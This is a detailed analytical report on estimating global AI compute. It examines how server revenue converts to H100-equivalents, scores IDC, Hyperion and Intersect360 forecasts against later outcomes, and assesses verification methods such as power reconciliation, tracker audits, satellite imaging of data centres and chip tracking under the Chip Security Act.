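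Chip counts have a related problem, because Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their suppliers. On that basis, a dollar spent on Google's TPUv6e in late 2025 bought about 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Part of the difference comes from the large profit margin in Nvidia's price.

The computing power represented by each dollar of server revenue can change with the mix of buyers, even if no chip improves. When Google installs TPUs in place of Nvidia GPUs, total spending may fall while capacity stays the same. Google and Broadcom have begun to sell TPUs directly to outside customers, presumably at a higher price than Google pays. If so, a million TPUs sold to those customers would add more revenue than a million sold to Google, but the same amount of computing power.

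### From sales to working capacity

Even a perfect conversion would give the computing power of servers sold in one quarter, and some of these servers may not start running for months. Assuming a delay of one quarter, Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating. Its data put sales in the third quarter of 2025 at about 3.9 million, so a delay of two quarters would lower the operating total to roughly 12 million.

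A constant delay between sale and operation would not affect the growth rate, but the delay may be getting longer. Stolarski and colleagues report that buyers are securing components and finished systems further ahead to guard against shortages and higher prices, and that power, cooling and unfinished buildings increasingly limit how fast companies can deploy AI systems. If sales grew 2.5-fold in a year and the delay rose from one quarter to two over that year, the capacity coming into operation would only double.

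Chip retirements matter much less for now. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last between three and six years, so owners may already be scrapping some A100s from 2022. Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s that year, but their combined computing power was only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Scrapping all of them would cut the total of 20 million H100-equivalents by about 1%.

The last factor in the formula is a peak speed, which chips rarely reach. At the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues used for a large training run, 5.2 million H100-equivalents would do as much work as 1.8 million running at full speed. Utilisation doesn't affect the growth rate if it stays the same, but a shift from training to running models could change it.

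Even a chip's peak speed depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI rates the GB200 and GB300 equally at 8 bits, at 2.53 H100-equivalents each. Its study of chip prices instead multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, and by that metric a GB300 is about 1.5 times as fast as a GB200. The GB300's extra speed is at 4 bits, so it benefits only developers who use 4-bit numbers.

### Does a stable bias save the trend?

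Defenders of market data can argue that these errors matter little when estimating growth, because a constant error cancels out of a growth rate, just as constant coverage does.

This is a reasonable argument, and it can be tested, because it requires the computing power bought per dollar to stay constant:

growth in computing power = growth in revenue × growth in computing power per dollar

The second factor, performance per dollar, was nearly constant for a while. Epoch AI estimates that, averaged over all AI chips sold, it rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most buyers were purchasing H100s. Someone who tracked only chip spending would have slightly underestimated growth in computing power. After Blackwell arrived, performance per dollar began to roughly double each year. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, so a forecaster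 who estimated computing power from spending alone would have missed almost half of the computing power bought that year.

More expensive memory biases the estimate in the opposite direction. If a company orders the same servers as last year and pays a third more, revenue grows by a third but the computing power purchased stays the same. In 2026, faster chips raised the computing power per dollar while component shortages lowered it. The resulting errors might cancel out in a particular quarter, but a forecaster cannot rely on that.

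The quarterly figures make the argument look even weaker. According to *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), GPU servers brought in $68.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This was only 1% more than in the second quarter of 2025. Over the same nine months, shifted back by one quarter to allow for assembly, spending on Nvidia's AI chips rose by about 46%, from $32.9 billion to $48.2 billion, according to Epoch AI. GPU-server revenue then jumped by 27% in a single quarter. A stable bias would not produce this mismatch, though part of it may be timing, since a server maker can hold chips for longer than a quarter.

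The defenders can do better by correcting revenue with an index of performance per dollar, much as economists adjust spending for inflation. Revenue from all accelerated servers grew by about 50% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Performance per dollar has risen by an average of 45% a year since 2023, without adjusting for inflation. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 2.2-fold. Using the 91% gain in 2025 instead gives about 2.9-fold. Epoch AI's own estimate of 2.5-fold growth in computing power is between these two figures.

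This is much closer than the uncorrected 50%. But Epoch AI builds the index from its chip counts, so the corrected figure is no longer an independent estimate. The index also covers only the accelerators, not the rest of the server, and it stops at the end of 2025. It uses a single price for most chips, so it would miss later changes in those chips' prices. A forecaster who applied the old trend to 2026 would be assuming the price jump had not changed how much computing power a dollar of server revenue buys.

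## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Market-research firms sell forecasts along with their figures for past quarters, and an electricity planner may need the forecasts more. Anyone can score them later with one formula:

error = outcome ÷ forecast − 1

If a firm forecasts $100 billion and the market reaches $120 billion, the error is +20%, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Firms also correct their past figures, and a reader who compares two releases without checking the baseline in each can mistake a correction for a forecast error.

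### When the past changes

IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 91% During the Fourth Quarter of 2024* (2025) put that quarter's revenue at $77.3 billion. A year later, Seminara and Fernandez's *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record of 444 billion* (2026) put it at $82.2 billion, 6.4% more. The whole increase came from ODM Direct, whose figure rose from $36.6 billion to $41.5 billion, while those for Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and IEIT Systems did not change. ODM Direct matters most for AI, but no single company can check its figure the way Dell can check its own line in IDC's table.

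Revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025 was 52.4% higher than the corrected figure for 2024, but 62% higher than the original figure.

IDC's published total for the first quarter of 2025 changed by only 1%, from $95.2 billion in June 2025 to $94.1 billion a year later. The difference may not be a correction, because IDC called the higher figure "market value" and the lower one "vendor revenue".

The AI infrastructure tracker had a much larger revision. In November 2024, IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Surpass the $100B USD Mark* put spending in the first half of that year at $31.8 billion, up 37% from a year earlier. Three months later, IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Surpass the $200Bn USD Mark* (2025) put the same figure at $47.4 billion, up 97%. Both releases cite the same taxonomy, so a new definition probably does not explain the change.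 The shares in the two releases imply that IDC raised its estimate for servers with accelerators from about $16 billion to almost $32 billion, which accounts for nearly all of the revision.

The error concerned months that had already passed. A forecaster using the November figures would have thought that spending took more than two years to double, while the February figures implied about one year.

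### IDC's server forecast for 2025

In June 2025, IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Value Will Reach 366 billion in 2025* (2025) forecast that the server market would grow 44.6% that year, to $366 billion. Seminara and Fernandez later reported revenue of $444.1 billion, 21% above the forecast.

The first quarter was over by the time IDC made this forecast, so it had to predict only the other three:

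forecast: $366.0 billion − $95.2 billion = $270.8 billion

outcome: $444.1 billion − $94.1 billion = $350.0 billion

Sales in those three quarters were about 29% above the forecast. IDC's forecast implied an average of $90.3 billion a quarter, a slight fall from the first quarter's record. Multiplying first-quarter sales by four would have given $381 billion for the year, which was closer to the actual total than IDC's forecast.

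Most of the error was in the forecast for servers that do not use x86 processors, the family made by Intel and AMD. IDC expected these servers to bring in $82.0 billion during 2025, but they brought in about $92 billion in the second half alone. Their revenue was $36.2 billion in the third quarter (Seminara and Fernandez, 2025, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 61% During the Third Quarter of 2025*) and $55.5 billion in the fourth.

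IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) provides the best full-year comparison, putting the 2025 market at $453.5 billion. It seems to use the same measure of value as the June 2025 forecast, since both imply a 2024 market of around $254 billion, while the growth rate for vendor revenue implies only $246 billion. By the value measure, the forecast was 5% too low for x86 servers. Non-x86 servers reached $155.0 billion, 89% above the forecast, and account for 83% of the forecast's total shortfall.

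IDC had anticipated part of this change. In its June release, it noted that large rack-scale systems were helping the market for Arm servers grow quickly. But growth rates that Seminara and Fernandez published later imply that sales of non-x86 servers had already reached about $28 billion in the first quarter. If IDC had a similar figure at the time, its forecast implied that sales would fall by more than a third, to about $18 billion a quarter.

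Cloud companies bought more AI servers and also switched to a different kind. Nvidia's newest racks combine its GPUs with its own Arm processors, and large buyers chose them over custom x86 designs. According to IDC, spending on Arm-based AI servers rose from $29.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $53.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while spending on accelerated x86 servers fell from $51.9 billion to $34.6 billion. Because a switch like this can make one hardware category grow much faster than the whole market, the 89% error overstates how badly IDC misjudged demand for AI. The 29% error for the last three quarters is a better measure.

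### How a forecast for 2029 passed a trillion dollars

IDC's long-range forecasts for AI infrastructure have risen much faster than its server forecast did. Between November 2024 and February 2025, IDC raised its forecast of 2028 spending from $107 billion to $223 billion, 2.1 times as much. The higher starting point accounts for a factor of about 1.5 and faster expected growth for a factor of about 1.4.

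Both forecasts were too low. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025* (2026) puts spending at $153 billion in 2024 and $318 billion in 2025. Spending passed the November forecast for 2028 by the end of the year IDC made it, and passed the February forecast three years early.

| Date of IDC's forecast | Spending in 2028 | Spending in 2029 | Spending in 2030 |
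|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $107 billion | – | – |
| February 2025 | $223 billion | – | – |
| October 2025 | – | $758 billion | – |
| February 2026 | – | $902 billion | – |
| April 2026 | – | Over $1 trillion | – |
| July 2026 | – | $1.08 trillion | $1.21 trillion |

IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758Bn USD Mark by 2029* (2025) explains one of these increases. IDC had expected demand for AI servers to slow in late 2025 and early 2026, but it dropped this assumption for the United States because the order pipelines of large vendors and buyers kept growing.

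IDC raised its forecast for 2029 by 42% between October 2025 and July 2026, but during the same period it overestimated spending for 2025. On 5 February 2026, Fernandez projected a 2025 total of $334 billion, and the result was $318 billion, 5% lower. The year was already over, so IDC was estimating the fourth quarter rather than predicting it. Its quarterly figures put the first three quarters at about $235 billion, which implied $99 billion for the fourth. IDC later reported $89.9 billion for that quarter, 9% less. The remaining $7 billion of the difference seems to come from lower estimates for the earlier quarters.

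A forecast that assumed the fourth quarter would match the third would have put the year at about $321 billion, an error of only 1%. IDC's forecasts have therefore been less accurate than a simple rule twice, once because IDC expected a slowdown and once because it expected too much growth. Two cases are too few to show that the simple rule is generally better, but a government that buys forecasts should at least compare them with it.

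Other firms have also raised their forecasts sharply. In May 2026, 451 Research raised its five-year forecast for AI infrastructure by 25%, according to S&P Global. Its previous forecast had relied on vendors' financial guidance, which the vendors kept beating. Companies often give investors cautious targets, so a forecast based on them tends to be too low in a boom. 451 Research also widened its definition to include more kinds of rented AI chips, which may account for part of the increase.

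Gartner raised its forecast of 2026 spending on data-centre systems by more than most firms' estimates of the entire HPC market. heise online's *IT Spending* reports that Gartner expects this spending to grow by 55.8%, to $788 billion. In early February, Gartner's growth forecast was more than 20 percentage points lower, which implies a total at least $100 billion smaller.

### Did the HPC market shrink or grow?

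Hyperion's HPC forecasts have been more accurate, at least for servers. In November 2024, Joseph and colleagues projected on-premises server sales of $25.4 billion for that year, up 23% from $20.6 billion. They later reported growth of 23.4%. They also expected server sales to grow by 15% a year over the longer term, and sales grew by 15.0% in 2025.

The forecast for total spending was less accurate. With about six weeks of 2024 left, Joseph and colleagues projected HPC and AI spending of $51.9 billion for the year. The following April, Hyperion Research reported $60 billion, 16% more. The new total included quantum computing, but Hyperion had estimated that whole market at only about $1 billion. Since the server forecast was nearly right, most of the gap probably comes from storage, software, maintenance and cloud spending, or from how Hyperion counted them.

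Hyperion also raised its 2028 forecast from $85.5 billion to more than $100 billion, according to insideHPC's *CPC Welcomes You to the Hyperion Research HPC/AI Market Update Breakfast Briefing*. This increase of at least 17% is about the same as the change in the 2024 total, so Hyperion had barely changed its view of future growth. A reader who saw only the two 2028 forecasts might wrongly think it had become much more optimistic.

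Hyperion and Intersect360 disagreed about whether the market would grow in 2025. Snell expected the HPC-AI market that Intersect360 tracks to shrink by 4.5%, mainly because the United States was cutting academic grants and the budgets of some national agencies. Joseph and colleagues later reported growth of 16.9% in the market that Hyperion tracks.

Differences in scope could account for much of this. In 2023, "non-traditional" suppliers that mostly sell AI servers made up about 27% of Hyperion's on-premises server market. Suppose they had the same share in 2024, and traditional suppliers' sales were flat in 2025, which is what Snell expected for HPC-AI servers. The non-traditional suppliers would then have needed growth of 56% to produce Hyperion's 15.0% growth in server sales:

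27% × 56% ≈ 15%

In a year when spending on AI infrastructure doubled, growth of 56% is plausible.

But scope is probably not the whole explanation. Snell's forecast appears under a heading that covers AI equipment in ordinary companies as well as HPC, so Intersect360 should have counted many of the same AI servers. Its later figures also suggest that the forecast was wrong even for the market as Intersect360 defines it. Intersect360 valued the HPC and enterprise AI segments together at $71.6 billion in 2025. A 4.5% decline would mean they were worth $75.0 billion in 2024.

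Intersect360 Research's *AI Market Surges 121% to $193B Worldwide in 2024* (2025) attributes $121 billion of the 2024 total of $193 billion to hyperscalers, which leaves $72 billion for all other segments, including AI clouds and sovereign data centres. Unless Intersect360 moved spending between segments, HPC and enterprise AI must have grown in 2025.

Early results can be misleading in this market too. In October 2025, Joseph and colleagues reported that growth had reached 25% in the first half of the year. Growth for the whole year was 16.9%. If the two halves of 2024 were equal, growth slowed to about 9% in the second half of 2025. Applying the first-half rate to the whole year would have overestimated the year's total by about 7%.

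### Forecasts that were too high

Since 2023, most large errors have come from underestimating demand, but supply shortfalls can also make forecasts too high. *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (October 2025) slightly lowered TrendForce's forecast for that year's growth in AI server shipments because of US restrictions on the H20 and small delays to Nvidia's GB300 and B300 systems.

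A much larger overestimate followed an earlier boom. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported to Congress that the country's servers and data centres had used about 61 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2006. If trends continued, it expected them to use more than 100 billion in 2011. The EPA relied on IDC's data and forecasts for the number of servers in use.

*Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010* (2011), by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, found that US data centres' electricity use had grown by about 36% in five years instead of doubling. The main reason was that companies had installed fewer servers than IDC had forecast, because the 2008 financial crisis had cut spending and virtualisation let them run several virtual servers on one machine. In 2016, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres had used about 70 billion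 kilowatt-hours in 2014, 30% less than the EPA had projected for 2011.

This case is a warning for anyone who now extrapolates AI server growth to 2030. The data on past shipments were good enough, but nobody had allowed for a recession or for how much companies would save by sharing machines. Forecasters today could make the same mistake if AI companies lose access to funding or learn to serve many more customers per chip.

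Forecasts that extended the TOP500's past growth were also too high, because growth slowed. The fastest machine passed one teraflop/s (10¹² operations per second) in 1997 and one petaflop/s, a thousand times as much, in 2008. Another thousandfold increase in 11 years would have brought it to one exaflop/s by mid-2019. But the fastest machine on the June 2019 list, Summit in the United States, reached only 0.149 exaflop/s. The first machine on the list to reach one exaflop/s, Frontier, arrived three years later.

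In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used similar trends to predict when computers would match the human brain. He estimated that this would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he expected supercomputers to reach early in the 2010s. Japan's K computer did so in 2011. The hardware forecast was good, but having that much computing power did not give anyone a human-level AI.

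By 2024 the TOP500 trend tracked AI compute poorly. Joseph and colleagues estimated that the compute used to train the largest language models was doubling every 5.6 months, about 11 times as fast as the top machine's HPL score. They also listed more than 45 exascale systems worth over $13 billion, most of which cannot have existed yet. A year later, they reported delays in delivering such systems. Five machines on the November 2026 TOP500 list had reached one exaflop/s, though this count excludes unlisted Chinese machines.

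### Have independent counts predicted any better?

Few of Epoch AI's forecasts have reached their target dates, so its track record is much shorter than IDC's. The Stargate site in Abilene had reached about 880 megawatts by September 2026, 12% less than the 1 gigawatt Epoch AI forecast for July.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* provides a second test. In its dataset, the performance of the leading AI supercomputer grew 2.5-fold a year, and the leader in March 2025, Colossus, had 200,000 chips. If each chip counts as one H100, the trend gives about 920,000 H100-equivalents for November 2026. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Colossus 2 had about 1.15 million, 25% more than the trend gives. The comparison is rough, because a data-centre site may contain more than one supercomputer, but the result is respectable for a 20-month extrapolation from an incomplete dataset.

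If a forecaster had extended Epoch AI's older trend of 3.3-fold annual growth through a year in which total world capacity grew 2.5-fold, they would have overestimated the total by about a third.

The forecasts in the table are scored by the same rule. The values for the leading AI supercomputer and the fastest TOP500 machine are extrapolated from published trends, and neither organisation issued them as forecasts.

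| Issuer or trend | Date | Target | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 2007 | US data-centre electricity, 2011 | Over 100 billion kWh | About 70 billion kWh (2014) | −30% or worse |
| TOP500 trend | 2008 | Fastest machine, mid-2019 | 1 exaflop/s | 0.149 exaflop/s | −85% |
| Joseph and colleagues (Hyperion) | November 2024 | HPC and AI spending, 2024 | $51.9 billion | $60 billion | +16% |
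| Joseph and colleagues (Hyperion) | November 2024 | On-premises HPC servers, 2024 | $25.4 billion | About $26 billion | +3% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, extended | March 2025 | Leading AI supercomputer, November 2026 | 920,000 H100-equivalents | About 1.15 million | +25% |
| IDC | June 2025 | Server revenue, 2025 | $366 billion | $444 billion | +21% |
| IDC | June 2025 | x86 servers, 2025 | $283.9 billion | $298.6 billion | +5% |
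| IDC | June 2025 | Non-x86 servers, 2025 | $82.0 billion | $155.0 billion | +89% |
| Epoch AI | November 2025 | Power at Stargate Abilene, July 2026 | 1,000 megawatts | About 880 megawatts (September) | −12% or worse |
| Fernandez (IDC) | February 2026 | AI infrastructure, 2025 | $334 billion | $318 billion | −5% |

The errors are not directly comparable, because predicting 11 years ahead is much harder than estimating a quarter that has just ended, and because dollars and H100-equivalents measure different things. The scores therefore do not show that independent counts predict better than market trackers.

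### Why forecasts for 2030 differ by more than a factor of two

Three firms that roughly agreed about the size of the market in 2025 disagree widely about 2030:

| Firm | 2025 | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | $318 billion | $1.21 trillion | 31% |
| S&P Global (451 Research) | $337 billion | $1.2 trillion | 28% |
| S&P Global (451 Research), hardware only | $298 billion | $946 billion | 26% |
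| Intersect360 Research | Over $300 billion | Over $520 billion | About 12% |

Differences in what the forecasts cover explain only a small part of the gap. 451 Research includes software and rented chips, but its forecast for hardware alone is still 80% above Intersect360's minimum of $520 billion.

Forecasters disagree mainly about how long hyperscalers will keep increasing their spending. In 2025, Snell expected hyperscalers' AI spending to level off after that year, while AI clouds and sovereign data centres kept growing. Intersect360 forecast that the whole AI market would grow by 20.4% a year from 2024 to 2029, which implies about $488 billion in 2029. The market then grew by 60.1% in 2025, yet Intersect360's new minimum for 2030 is only slightly higher than its earlier forecast for 2029. Intersect360 seems to have treated the strong year as spending that arrived early, while IDC raised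 its long-term forecast in response to the same boom.

IDC also expects growth to slow, but later. It forecasts that the whole server market will grow by 45.5% in 2027, to just over $1 trillion, and reach $1.58 trillion in 2030, which implies growth of about 16% a year after 2027. The forecast assumes that hyperscalers carry out their announced capital spending, which is roughly double the 2025 level. IDC lists a cut in that spending, because of doubts about returns, among the main risks. It expects a similar slowdown in Asia-Pacific outside China and Japan. According to Telecompaper's *APAC AI infrastructure spending to exceed USD 32 bln by 2030*, IDC expects AI infrastructure spending there to grow by 67% in 2026 but to be less than double its current level by 2030.

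Intersect360's forecast of "over $520 billion" in 2030 already looks low given the 2026 results. Servers with accelerators brought in $86.6 billion in the first quarter, according to Seminara and Fernandez, and $114.9 billion in the second, according to Stolarski and colleagues. If sales stay at the second-quarter level for the rest of the year, the 2026 total will be about $431 billion. The market would then need to grow less than 5% a year on average to reach $520 billion in 2030. That would mean the boom had nearly stopped by the end of 2026, which could happen if AI companies run short of money or power. The word "over" does allow for somewhat faster growth.

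IDC and 451 Research agree on $1.2 trillion, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both have raised their forecasts in response to the same company announcements. Both could be wrong if hyperscalers change their plans. A planner who has to choose a range today could reasonably use $500 billion to $1.2 trillion, where the lower end represents a sharp slowdown. Judging by IDC's past errors, even the upper end could be too low.

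IDC's forecast of $685.1 billion in server revenue for 2026 can be tested much sooner. Revenue in the first two quarters was $288.9 billion, so the other two would have to average $198 billion to meet the forecast, 19% more than the record second quarter. If they only match that record, revenue for the year will be about $622 billion, 9% below the forecast.

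## How could the figures be verified?

Anyone checking the accuracy of IDC's server forecasts has to compare them with IDC's own later figures, so an error that affects both would go unnoticed. Finding such an error requires evidence from another source. The ways to get it range from comparing figures that companies and researchers have already published, which is the least intrusive, to sending inspectors into data centres, which is the most.

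### Matching chips with electricity

An accelerator leaves several records behind it. TSMC knows how many it made, Nvidia how many it sold, the owner how many it installed, and the utility how much power the site can draw. Comparing such records is called reconciliation:

chips sold = chips running + chips awaiting installation + chips retired + chips unaccounted for

A similar equation links production with sales, with the chip maker's inventory as the difference.

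Epoch AI's figures for January 2026 can serve as an example. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives more than 15 million H100-equivalents and more than 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each, with no error range. The 10 gigawatts cover only the chips. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by about 1.74 to include the other computing equipment, then by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other losses:

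10 gigawatts × 1.74 × 1.2 ≈ 21 gigawatts

10 gigawatts × 1.74 × 1.4 ≈ 24 gigawatts

If the world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 22 gigawatts, the chip count would look right. If they had 40, the count would probably be missing many chips. How large a gap has to be before it means anything depends on the errors on both sides. If these are independent, they combine as follows:

combined error = √(error in chip count² + error in power estimate²)

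| Error in chip count | Error in power estimate | Gap needed to stand out | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 2.1 million |
| 20% | 15% | 25% | 3.8 million |
| 40% | 30% | 50% | 7.5 million |

The error sizes in the table are illustrative. Epoch AI's intervals for individual chips mostly run from two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate, which is close to the bottom row. Errors for different chips partly cancel, so the middle row is a reasonable guess for the world total. A government with sales records from chip makers and meter readings from utilities might achieve the accuracy in the top row.

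Even then, global reconciliation could miss the largest AI data centre in the world. Colossus 2 has about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, roughly half the smallest gap in the table. Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the chips diverted to China by the end of 2025 is smaller still, at 660,000. Reconciliation could reveal a large mistake in the price of Nvidia's chips, but not a hidden cluster.

Installation delays can also create a gap when nothing is wrong, since Epoch AI estimates that a fifth of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running. The January figure mostly avoids this problem by accident, because it left out most of the last quarter's sales.

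The electricity side of the comparison is also incomplete. Epoch AI's list of sites covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, so the rest cannot be matched to a site. Broader lists also include data centres that run websites and company software. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), for example, counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and puts the United States at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026. It also reports that published estimates of China's capacity differ 15-fold. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells a competing estimate, so it has a reason to stress the disagreement, but even a twofold difference would make the check useless for China.

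Reconciling site estimates with sales is more practical for a single company's chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared the chips at one Huawei site with the company's sales. They estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026 and that the site used about 11% of them. If they had found more 910Cs at a few sites than Huawei had sold, at least one estimate would have been wrong. The test is weak here because they used the sales data to work out which chips the site contained.

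### Auditing the market trackers

A government could also examine how a market-research firm arrives at its figures. An auditor with confidential access could find out which parts of IDC's server total are its own estimates and concentrate on checking those. Suppose IDC had exact figures for every brand-name vendor but was wrong by 20% about ODM Direct, which accounted for 53.9% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The total would be wrong by about 11%.

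Vendors could attest to their sales by signing statements that carry a penalty if false. These statements would be most useful if buyers attested to their purchases too. If a contract manufacturer attests that it sold 50,000 servers to a hyperscaler, the hyperscaler should attest that it bought 50,000. An honest mistake by either company would then show up as a mismatch.

The easiest improvement would be for IDC to publish its revisions. Many national statistics offices do this for economic growth, so users can see how far first estimates tend to move. IDC has raised its estimate of one quarter's server revenue by 6.4% and its estimate of half a year's AI infrastructure spending by 49%. Two revisions are too few to calculate an error range, but IDC could calculate one from its full history of revisions.

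An audit would make the revenue figures more reliable but no easier to convert into computing power. It would also identify only the buyers of servers, since a server maker does not know who rents its machines. Nvidia may know more. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, Nvidia now makes neoclouds list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates any GPUs. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. A regulator who obtained these lists should treat the capacity figures with caution, because a neocloud that wants scarce chips has a reason to exaggerate them.

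Customer records became more important in November 2026. Until then, US rules generally let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad. Faisal reports that since 19 November, an overseas data centre has needed a US licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. US export rules usually calculate these points by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 points, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Officials cannot enforce this rule by locating chips, because a data centre can break it with chips that are in a permitted location.

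### Comparing company statements with satellite images

Satellite images don't require the cooperation of a data center's owner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses ordinary optical images to check what companies said about two sites.

The company Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free satellite image from the day before, with a resolution of ten metres per pixel, shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth, so the announcement was accurate.

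On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and builders were still working on them in late May and June. The steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the study acknowledges, but it had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 for the first phase. A monitor who relied on the original opening date would have counted the capacity more than a year too early.

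The other site is Colossus, the older of the two Colossus data centres in Memphis. Local permits allowed its owner, xAI, to install 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. A satellite image from October shows 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines that the authorities had approved by then. The study concludes that xAI was complying, although one image shows only how many turbines were there that day.

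The number of turbines was easy to verify because the permit stated it and anyone could count them. Computing power is much harder to check. Epoch AI's cooling method gives between 200 and 500 megawatts for Colossus, compared with a published figure of 300. The study also used a substation's size to estimate its capacity at about 150 megawatts. The local utility later gave the same figure, but another substation of similar size supplied 142 megawatts, so the method is only approximate.

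Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images reveal too little about the number, type and power use of chips to help much in tracking compute. The study mostly accepts this and recommends images for checking construction and visible equipment rather than for measuring computing power. Its author also helped annotate images for Epoch AI's data-centre project, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch AI's methods.

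Satellites cannot see inside a finished data centre, but an image taken before the roof goes on may show the floor layout, from which an analyst might estimate the number of rows of racks. This works only if someone is already watching the site. According to the study, analysts are unlikely to be able to find large data centres reliably from images alone, because the buildings look too ordinary. Smaller data centres may occupy existing offices or industrial buildings. Cloud cover can delay an image, and equipment differs between countries. In hot places such as the Emirates, the substation may be indoors.

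A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, monthly images of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $1.2 million a year, about as much as the US data-centre survey that EIA has proposed. A government could easily afford this, but few universities or local groups could.

### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

China is a harder test, since foreign researchers have fewer public records to work with. Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, in five steps:

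1. They separated the AI buildings from the rest. All three zones of the campus have nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers, so they probably do not contain powerful AI chips. Four buildings remained.
2. They estimated from the cooling equipment that these four could support 286 megawatts of IT power.
3. They looked for signs of operation. One image seems to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades have moved in between. Three of the buildings were running by August 2026.
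4. They assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling four months earlier, which gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.
5. They converted the chips into 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Epoch AI's directory entry for the site gives only 216 megawatts for the same four buildings. The figure is lower because Epoch AI applies the reported occupancy rate for the Horinger area, about 76% of racks, to each building. If all their racks were occupied, the three working buildings would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate therefore depends partly on a written source that satellite images can't be used to check.

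The dates are more reliable than the amount of compute, but they can also be wrong. In February 2025, one of the buildings was complete except for some cooling towers. A crane still stood over it in March 2026, and Epoch AI didn't count it as operational until May. An analyst who had counted it as soon as the structure was up would have been more than 14 months early.

The upper end of the interval is almost four times the lower end, but the estimate is precise enough for some questions. Even at 141,000 H100-equivalents, Horinger would have only about an eighth of the compute of Colossus 2. So export-control officials can be confident that one of China's largest AI sites is far behind the American leader, even though they cannot tell from these images whether it has 50,000 or 130,000 H100-equivalents.

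### Measuring heat

Thermal images could help show whether a finished building is in use. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells such images, published one of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5 metres per pixel. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu says its images can show whether all or only part of a site is working, and which substations and cooling systems are under load. The company launched a second thermal satellite in March 2026.

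So far, the evidence for thermal imaging comes mostly from a vendor describing its own product. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal images as a subject for future research, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal cameras on drones to detect when a site starts running. Heat indicates that machines are using electricity at the moment of the image, but not whether they are training an AI model, answering customers' queries or mining bitcoin. The Rockdale site, for example, belongs to a bitcoin-mining company.

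### Tracking chips after export

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, much as governments register cars. The owner would have to report every sale or move. A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is.

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. It would require the Commerce Department to make companies track advanced AI chips after exporting them. Companies could do this through inspections, attestations or signals from the chip, depending on what the department chose, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

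By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first publicly backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On the same day, Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

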